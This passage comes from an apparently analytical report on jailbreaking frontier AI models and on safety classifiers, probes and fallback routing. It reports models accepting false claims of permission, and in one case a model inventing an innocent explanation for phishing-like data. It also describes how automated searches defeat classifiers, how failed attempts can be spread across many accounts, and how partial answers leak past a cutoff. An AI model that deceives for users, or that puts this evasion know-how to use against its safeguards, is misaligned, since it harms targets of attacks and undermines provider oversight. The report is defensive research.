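In at least the OpenAI test, UK AISI also used accounts that the company had exempted from bans. It expects that repeated flags would get an ordinary account closed. Suppose a provider closed an account after every 1,000 queries on average and each new account cost $20. An attacker making 660,000 queries would need about 660 accounts, which would add $13,200 to the $330. The real figure could be much higher or lower, depending on how quickly the provider closes accounts and how much attackers pay for new ones.

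The search also covered only part of the defence. The researchers got past the main model's refusals with a simple jailbreak that a person had found, a step they describe as much easier than beating the classifiers. The OpenAI result covers only request screening, while the company's full system for GPT-5 also checked answers.

The institute told both companies about the result before publishing it, and both developed countermeasures, so the result doesn't establish that the same search would work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It probably remains true that a classifier can withstand a great deal of human effort and still give an automated search enough information to defeat it. The search sets off many flags before it succeeds, so the institute recommends batch-level monitoring.

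### Hours of human effort

Companies often describe a safeguard's strength by how long people have spent trying to break it. Before the institute's search, people had spent more than 3,700 hours red teaming Anthropic's classifiers, and only one attack had fully succeeded.

One success in 3,700 hours is an impressive record, but a single success is too little data to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If successes occur at random, the result is compatible with a true rate as high as one in about 700 hours or lower than one in 100,000. The total also counts all hours equally, whether a specialist or a beginner spent them. Ten people who each try the same familiar trick for an hour learn much less than one person who spends ten hours developing a new one.

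Experts can need much less time, according to Davies' figures. His team at the UK institute broke one model in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. A second model, released six months after the first, took more than seven hours. At the end of 2025, the team needed from about 30 minutes to five hours to break the latest models, depending on the company, and it had broken every model it had tried.

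By mid-2026, Gleave thought a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards, up from minutes in earlier estimates. These estimates are rough and come from different teams, and no one has run the same test with the same people over the whole period. But the increase is too large to dismiss as a difference in method, and it fits FAR.AI's results for the two companies.

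Davies and Gleave differ on the outlook for defenders. Davies said in December 2025 that the field was a long way from solving the problem, because attackers had responded to every improvement with more sophisticated methods. Gleave argued for about a decade that attackers had the advantage, but now thinks defenders can win in one important case, when an attacker wants detailed help with a harmful project over many exchanges. The attacker then has to keep the model cooperative and coherent for thousands of words without any monitor noticing.

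Their views are closer than they sound. A safeguard that an expert can break in several weeks is still vulnerable, as Davies says, but it will stop most people who would misuse the model. They still disagree about whether automation will make the expert's skill easy to obtain. The UK institute's search is evidence that it could, although the weeks needed to reproduce the method suggest that this hadn't happened by early 2026.

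### What "none found" establishes

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the same 1,500 combinations that produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini, so weak attacks don't explain their clean results. Someone who combined known techniques from the internet without much thought would probably have failed against either model in July 2026.

The result is much less informative about an attacker who learns from each failure. The UK institute's $330 is compatible with FAR.AI's minimum of $14,000 for Anthropic's model because the two figures describe different products and searches. The $14,000 applies only to someone drawing at random from FAR.AI's pool. A better method can cost far less per success, even when the pool contains no working jailbreak.

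"None found" also refers to universal jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that worked on 70% of the cyber requests would have counted as a failure, although a single good answer may be enough for some cyberattacks. FAR.AI tested the models in short chats with at most a few scripted follow-up messages, not as agents on long tasks. The tests would have missed any jailbreak that needs a long conversation to work.

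The result also doesn't show that GPT-5.6 never had a universal jailbreak, since OpenAI says it found and closed off some itself. Testing ought to work this way, but a clean result then describes the safeguards only at the time of the test, after the developer has fixed the problems it knows about. A later change to the model or its classifiers could introduce new problems.

The public may also not hear about the jailbreaks that people do find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that confidentiality agreements can prevent researchers from publishing what they find, and that researchers may hesitate to report jailbreaks because the testing breaks the providers' rules. FAR.AI has experience of this problem both as a publisher of results and as a tester of models for developers before release. Its leaderboard report describes the safeguards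 of the two strongest models as "still imperfect", based on recent testing by its own team and others, even though its published count for both is zero.

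## Jailbreaks found in real misuse

Known attackers have mostly used much simpler methods than researchers do. Some of the best evidence comes from logs that criminals exposed online by mistake. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos, a security research group at the technology company Cisco, collected many of these logs and published its analysis, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, on August 4, 2026.

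### A plain claim of permission

In most of the jailbreaks, the user claimed to have permission and the model complied, often without asking for proof. Some users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. The researchers found no sophisticated tricks in the logs.

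In one case, a user wanted to email tens of millions of addresses in the name of an old social network. The model objected that some of the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the user replied that the addresses belonged to former members, the model withdrew its objection and made up an innocent explanation for why some of the data carried another company's name.

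Refusals did not always prevent misuse. A user who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs got a model to build a tool for flooding targets with traffic, claiming it was to test a home network. The model resisted further requests as the real purpose became clearer, but it had already supplied the basic tool. Another attacker switched to an uncensored model after one model refused requests, and went on to copy an app's database containing records of more than 1,300 users.

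Models were also inconsistent between conversations. In one Brazilian operator's logs, the model refused to attack a live website without written authorisation, but in other sessions it accepted the words "my own site" and helped to attack passwords. The logs record about 1.9 million password guesses, none of which worked, so getting past a model's refusals did not guarantee a successful attack.

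A false claim of permission can work as a jailbreak even though it is worded like the honest claims security professionals make every day. One set of logs seemed to come from a legitimate researcher who had prepared more than 40 bug bounty findings with a model's help. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for flaws for a living (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

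Cisco Talos does not report how many logs or users it studied, so "most of the time" can't be turned into a success rate. The researchers also struggled to tell whether some users were working for a client. Some apparent failures may therefore be cases where a model correctly helped someone who had permission.

The sample also over-represents careless attackers, since careful ones don't leave their logs where others can find them. Careless attackers probably use simpler jailbreaks on average, but they aren't all beginners. One group in the sample had built an attack system that ran without human supervision and broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, with little or no resistance from the models.

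A second set of recovered logs comes from an intrusion into Mexican government bodies, in which attackers collected about 150 gigabytes of data. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes jailbreak attempts and repeated rewording of prompts in those logs. An automated search would do this work for the attacker, but a person can also do it by hand.

### A commercial tool built on Claude

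*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller known as Trim. The security company Cato Networks published it in July. On March 13, 2026, Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus on a Russian-language crime forum. By June 21 he was advertising an automated tool that scans websites for security flaws, with free access for the first 50 testers. The tool used Claude Opus 4.8 to work on the most serious flaws and GLM-5, a Chinese open model, to write reports. It could reportedly assess a website in under ten minutes.

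The evidence for this case is mostly Trim's own posts. They show that he was promoting such a tool, but not how many people used it or whether it led to any successful attacks. He was still looking for partners to help him make money from it. Maor calls the story a blueprint that the whole criminal underground is beginning to follow, but one seller and some encouraging forum replies are weak evidence for that. Cato also sells protection against such attacks.

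Trim claimed that his tool used a modified version of Anthropic's leaked instructions for Fable 5. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that another forum user had claimed to have extracted and bypassed those instructions one day after the model's release. Neither claim is good evidence that anyone defeated Fable 5's safeguards, because Trim's tool ran on Opus and having a model's instructions does not get a request past a separate classifier.

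His posts give more information about the price of access. Trim directed readers to a reseller who offered Claude API keys for $4. The hypothetical attacker in the first section paid $20 for each new account and spent $450 per successful jailbreak, including the accounts. If a $4 key lasted as long as one of those accounts, a success would cost $130. If the key was stolen and its owner also paid for the queries, the cost would fall to $80. How long such keys last is unknown, but closing accounts is a weaker deterrent when replacements are this cheap.

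### What providers found on their own systems

Providers can see activity that never appears in a leaked log or a forum post. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In many of them, the attackers' main achievement was getting access under someone else's name. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys and mixed his requests with their owners' requests. He broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he targeted.

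Other operations gave the model little reason to refuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed how the studio made its money.

The biological cases offer some evidence that classifiers work, though they also show users working around restrictions. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange about a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that served researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers began sending prompts that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developers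 regained access within days.

Another researcher, studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. It does not claim that any of the scientists in these cases intended harm. The safeguards seem to have limited the help the scientists got from Claude's strongest models without stopping their research.

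Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the operations it describes, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. That is encouraging for Fable 5, but the model was public for less than three months of the period covered, and Anthropic can only report misuse it detects. It also chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often any method works.

Google's findings are similar to those from the recovered logs. In 2026 Google Cloud described hackers who used invented security-expert roles to get Gemini's help looking for flaws in network equipment. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a summary by Larsen, an analyst at Google, reports that attackers had earlier posed as students in a hacking competition. Google and Cisco obtained their evidence in different ways, which makes it more likely that false professional claims are common.

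### Boko Haram's trained users

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members to jailbreak models. The source is a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members told her that foreign jihadists had trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. Trained users got outside help when a model refused and switched accounts when they lost one. ASIS International reports that commanders said each AI unit had five to 20 people.

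Former members credited the tools with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. Juelich does not measure how much AI contributed, and interviews are weaker evidence of this than logs would be. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so some accounts may be second-hand.

She also did not test whether the same methods work against the latest safeguards. Much of the training took place before providers introduced dedicated classifiers in 2025, so the study is not good evidence about Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. But not all newer models are better protected in this area. In July 2026, FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for explosives on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

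The study's most useful lesson for providers is probably that an organised group can repeat and improve its jailbreak attempts without special software. Red-teaming exercises often measure how long one expert needs to succeed, whereas Boko Haram reportedly had coaches, several accounts and people who could pass on whatever worked.

### No confirmed criminal use of automated discovery

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of criminals using software to discover jailbreaks, although they do use AI to automate their attacks.

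Interest in automated jailbreak discovery seems to be growing. In 2023, Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* found little evidence that criminals were developing new jailbreaks. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens describes users of forums and messaging channels experimenting with automatic retries, tests across several models and repeatable jailbreak workflows between July 2025 and July 2026. These are components of an automated search, though Stevens names no attack that depended on such a search.

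The documented case closest to automated jailbreak discovery involves an AI laboratory that was trying to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic reports that the laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Trying thousands of variants and keeping those that work is very close to automated discovery, but the laboratory's aim was to train a competing model, and Anthropic does not say whether software invented the techniques.

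The lack of known criminal use is only modest evidence that criminals don't use automated jailbreak discovery. Cisco Talos describes about ten operations in detail. If a quarter of all attackers used automated discovery, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time, and a sample of careless attackers could miss them more often. The logs also come from coding assistants, whereas someone automating the search for jailbreaks would probably write a program that sends requests directly to the API.

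Anthropic's silence is somewhat stronger evidence, because an automated search sets off flags and so should be easier for a provider to notice than a single false claim of permission. But an attacker with enough accounts could spread the failures across them. In a campaign that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak. At that rate, the 660,000 queries in the UK AI Security Institute's search would take a little over five hours, with fewer than 200 from each account. Few criminals have such resources, but the campaign shows that it is possible to obtain large numbers of accounts.

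### Why providers might prepare anyway

Criminals may avoid automated discovery simply because they don't need it. A false claim of permission costs nothing, and Trim told his readers that they could rent a server for $3 an hour to run an open model with its refusals removed. If providers make the simple methods less reliable, and their models remain much more capable than open ones, automated search becomes more worthwhile. Today's low rate of automated attacks would then be a poor guide to the rate after safeguards improve.

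Attackers have also used this kind of search outside jailbreaking. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and kept changing the malware until it went undetected. The UK institute's search used the same kind of feedback from classifiers, and its queries cost a few hundred dollars.

The strongest reason to start early is that safeguards take about a year to get ready, by Gleave's estimate, while Trim went from a forum tutorial to an advertised product in about three months. Developing a good search method is still difficult, but only one person has to do it before others can buy the result. A provider that waits for the first criminal case may have to build its defences while buyers are already using the tool.

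This argument is convincing for models that could help with the most serious attacks, but less so for weaker models, because attackers can easily switch to another model and the extra restrictions would mostly affect honest users. Defences against automated search may also do little about the misuse that Cisco Talos found, because a false claim of permission can work on the first try.

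## Classifiers that screen each request and answer

A provider can deal with false claims of permission by blocking certain tasks for everyone. Safety classifiers do much of this blocking, and their flags also help decide which requests go to a weaker model and which accounts are reviewed more closely. Nearly all the public figures on how well classifiers work come from the companies that built them, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search, which got past classifiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI, is one of the few outside tests of the classifiers themselves.

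### How to build a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first system. Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the rules forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The rules about what to allow matter because a classifier that has learned only what to block will tend to block chemistry in general.

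A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers to match the rules. Software translated and reworded these examples and combined them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. The team also added a large pool of harmless material to reduce false positives. Because the examples are generated, the company can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and producing new training data, without waiting to collect examples from real attackers.

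Training produced two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. Chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it, so the answer classifier has to judge it before it is complete. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. The cutoff mechanism also needs testing. In Anthropic's trial, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, and one attack looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the error.

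However much a provider trains a classifier, it still has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the combination that blocked the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers were allowed to wrongly block at most an extra 0.5% of one public collection of chatbot conversations.

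### The first results came from two different systems

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None found a jailbreak that made the prototype answer all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the company could not have sold it in that form.

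The team then built a cheaper, less strict system for chemical weapons only. In automated tests, it cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal figure is a rough estimate because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

People had not spent thousands of hours attacking this second system, so the paper does not describe a single system that both withstood that much human effort and rarely disrupted ordinary use. Covering more subjects also raises the false-positive rate. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

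The classifiers provided nearly all of the protection against a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The first figure was probably so low because participants had reworded their questions until many of the answers were no longer harmful.

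### Checking both sides of the conversation

Using separate classifiers for requests and answers proved to be a weakness, because a classifier without access to the request can miss a harmful answer in disguised language. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer alongside the request as it is generated.

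This was better but took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers tried a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. A flag at the first stage only leads to another check, so the first stage can be oversensitive without annoying users. In the final version, a probe (a very small classifier that works on the main model's activations) screened all traffic and passed on about 5.5% of it.

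| System | Computing cost relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities per million red-team queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

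The cost saving is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The gain in security is less certain than it looks in the table, because it rests on very few vulnerabilities. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older classifiers and one in 198,000 against the final system. If both were equally weak, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding no more than one of those 14 in the final system. The red-teaming rounds also used different questions and rewards.

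Nobody in the final round found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, which is a good result. However, the paid programme also found none for the two-stage cascade, and expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% for the final system. The 2025 paper measured a different system on a different sample. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison shows a smaller drop of about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. They also found that the cascade without the probe refused fewer requests than the one with it.

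### How a probe works

A language model computes a new set of activations for each token and normally discards them once it has used them. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the set by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = *σ*(*w* · *x* + *b*).

Here *x* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and the function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples.

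The main model has to compute *x* anyway, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an open model with 27 billion parameters, for which a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, and one misleading token could stop a harmless answer. Anthropic's probe therefore averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, so it flags an answer only when several in a row look harmful.

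Probes take little compute, and they also tend to make different mistakes from separate classifiers. On Anthropic's red-teaming data, the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also worked better than combining two separate classifiers. Layered defences need this partial independence, and there is little other public evidence that any of them have it. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

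Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final output. But the classifier Kramár and colleagues selected, which did much worse on new jailbreaks than on known ones, was also a probe. It covered a different subject and checked only requests, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, though it does show that using activations doesn't guarantee protection against new attacks.

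### Finding one bad request in a million tokens

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request can be anywhere in them. If a probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, the many harmless tokens outweigh the few suspicious ones. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, such a probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

Taking the highest score instead of the average fixes this but causes more false alarms on long prompts, because any one of a million tokens can trigger one. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

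As a compromise, the selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although the researchers had trained it only on short prompts. Training a more conventional probe on long prompts also worked, but training cost 22 times as much.

The probe did about as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Both missed 8.6% of short attacks that used no jailbreak. The probe was worse at detecting attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, missing 26% of them, while Flash missed 14%. A cascade that sent only the uncertain cases to Flash cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, though the margins of error were wide. These results come from test sets and don't show how often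 the deployed probes flag Gemini's users.

The choice of threshold also determined which users would be wrongly flagged more often. Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions less than half the weight of missed attacks. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless security questions. Security questions are harder to classify anyway, but the weights also made wrongly flagging a security professional count for much less than wrongly flagging an ordinary programmer.

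### The safety margin and four kinds of cyber request

A provider also has to decide what the classifier should block. Anthropic published four categories of cyber request when it restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026. Two of them are "dual use", meaning the same work can serve defenders or attackers.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
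| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other available models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Installing security patches | Allow, apart from false positives |

The categories depend more on who gains more from help with a task than on whether the task is innocent. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited work, such as testing whether a program can evade security software. Analysing existing malware counts as benign, though it may sound more alarming.

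Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful requests for high-risk work differ in who is asking and with what authority. Logs recovered by Cisco Talos show that the text of a request can't establish either. Blocking the whole category stops users who falsely claim permission, but it also stops those who have it.

The safety margin falls within the last two categories, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin also limits what a narrow jailbreak can achieve, because an attacker who gets just past the boundary reaches only material that was probably harmless. A company can therefore suffer many jailbreaks without giving anyone serious help. But a wide margin also makes the word "jailbreak" less informative, since some jailbreaks unlock only help that weaker models give freely.

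At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% in the earlier table, which counts single requests to an older model, with classifiers for weapons rather than cyberattacks. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of requests at random, a session of 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one interruption. In practice the flags aren't random, so a security engineer may be interrupted far more often than a novelist.

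### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will produce, on average, 9.5 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about one flag in 106 is correct. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, false flags rise to about 10,000, and about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

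In general, if a share *h* of requests is harmful and the classifier flags a share *t* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the proportion of flags that are correct is

*t* × *h* / (*t* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)).

When harmful requests are very rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on how often the classifier flags harmless requests. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches every harmful request but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones will be right in only about one flag in 101. To be right half the time, it would have to flag fewer than about one harmless request in 100,000.

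By the same arithmetic, a wider safety margin mostly affects ordinary users. If widening it raises the catch rate from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, the provider stops an average of 0.4 more harmful requests per million and blocks 9,000 more harmless ones. That is about 22,500 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful request stopped.

Whether the wider margin is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. A provider might accept inconveniencing 22,500 people to stop a request that would help someone make a biological weapon, but not to stop one for a common software flaw. Kramár and colleagues' weights give a rough idea of how one team judged this trade-off. If one request in every 100,000 is an attack, the weights imply that missing an attack is about as bad as wrongly flagging 10,000 ordinary requests. By that standard, the wider margin in this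 example would not be worthwhile.

All these numbers depend on *h*, which is hard for a provider to know because it doesn't see the harmful requests that its classifiers miss. Attackers running an automated search may also send hundreds of thousands of harmful requests in a day, in which case a far larger share of that day's flags would be correct.

False positives do less damage when a flag doesn't interrupt anyone. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the system found 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A million harmless conversations would still produce 10,000 false flags, which is presumably why each assessment includes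 a priority score for human reviewers. The figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't reflect any misuse that both systems miss.

### Fewer false positives without a weaker defence?

Moving a classifier's threshold only exchanges false positives for missed attacks, or the reverse. A classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones can reduce false positives without missing more attacks, and Anthropic's work on biology suggests there was plenty of room for such improvement.

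Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. On August 7, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier. Staff had rewritten the constitution with advice from outside experts to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable Opus 5.

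An 85% drop in false positives is large, even if most flags are probably still wrong. In the example above, it would cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.15%, and about one flag in 160 would then be right.

It is also easier to improve on a classifier that blocks nearly everything. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't give miss rates for the old and new versions, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one. The meaning of the 85% figure has also shifted. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, so a professional virologist may have noticed little change.

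Anthropic acknowledges that its cyber figures reflect both causes. With Fable 5.1, users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic had decided to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still sent requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws to Opus models. Commercial pressure may have played a part. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interventions as a major complaint among developers. It also quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

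The trend has continued. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Customers can check the first claim against their own experience, but the second is much harder to check from outside. Anthropic commissioned two organisations to test Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, though, and Gray Swan ran further automated tests. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

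## Routing flagged requests to a less capable model

A false positive inconveniences a user less if another model still answers the question. Some providers therefore send flagged requests on certain subjects to a fallback model, and Anthropic's Claude Fable models are the best-documented example.

### What happens after a flag

A developer might ask Fable 5.2 for a working exploit to prove that a flaw in her own company's software is real. If a classifier flags the request in Claude's apps, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers in the same conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, she sees a notice about the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it.

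The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory, so text the user never typed may trigger a flag. For example, a malware report that Claude opens during a search could trigger one.

The topic of the request determines which model takes over. The newer Opus models also have fallbacks, which Anthropic describes in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

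| Flagged subject | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Some work on building frontier AI models | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

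Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to significant risk. The fallback model can also refuse, since Opus has its own safeguards.

The rules were simpler at launch in June 2026. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told developers that Opus 4.8 was the fallback for every topic related to biology and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 also took over some requests that could help someone copy Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract hidden reasoning on both Fable and Opus, presumably because it doesn't want anyone to copy either model.

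Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% counts sessions in which the safeguards triggered, but one flag can affect many answers. After a switch in the apps, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. In the earlier example of a session with 50 requests, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 5% of sessions will have at least one false flag. If nobody switches back, the weaker model will answer about half the requests in those sessions, or about 2.5% of all requests, which is 25 times the share that the classifier flagged.

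Switching back to the original model doesn't always help, because the request that caused the flag is still in the conversation and can cause another flag. Anthropic suggests editing the request first. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they decide what to do next.

### Fallback is optional on the API

Developers who use Fable through the API have to configure fallback themselves. If they don't, a flagged request ends in a refusal, normally with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" that their software can read. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers can let the company choose the fallback model or specify up to three models themselves. The response identifies the model that answered.

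This arrangement can easily have gaps. Each request has to include the fallback setting, and Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests without it. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the refusal stands. When several AI agents work on a task together, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the weaker model, so the result can combine output from both models.

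Once a conversation has fallen back, the API normally sends later requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so the customer doesn't pay for attempts that Fable's classifiers would probably block again.

A classifier can also flag an answer partway through. If the application displays text as the model produces it, the fallback model continues from what Fable has already written. An attacker therefore keeps the stronger model's partial answer, and the protection depends on how early the classifier flags it.

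### Why route instead of refusing?

In the earlier example of a million requests, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produced about 1,000 false flags. If the weaker model's answers are worth 80% as much to users as Fable's, users lose about as much value when those requests go to the weaker model as they would from 200 refusals. The provider could therefore send about 5,000 harmless requests to the weaker model with the same total loss to users as refusing 1,000.

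Fallback therefore makes a wide safety margin easier to justify. Bricken and colleagues give a similar reason for the launch rules, saying that the rules let Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner for everything outside biology and cybersecurity. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8.

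80% may be far too high for those users. Someone who pays for Fable because Opus can't solve a hard security problem gains little from Opus's answer. An average over all users can hide this, because most false flags could be on simple questions that either model answers well.

Compared with refusing a flagged request, automatically sending it to a less capable model gives an attacker little more than convenience, as long as that model is on general sale with the same safeguards. Anyone can select Opus, and Anthropic tells users with automatic switching turned off that they can send a blocked message to a less capable model themselves.

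### The gap between the two models

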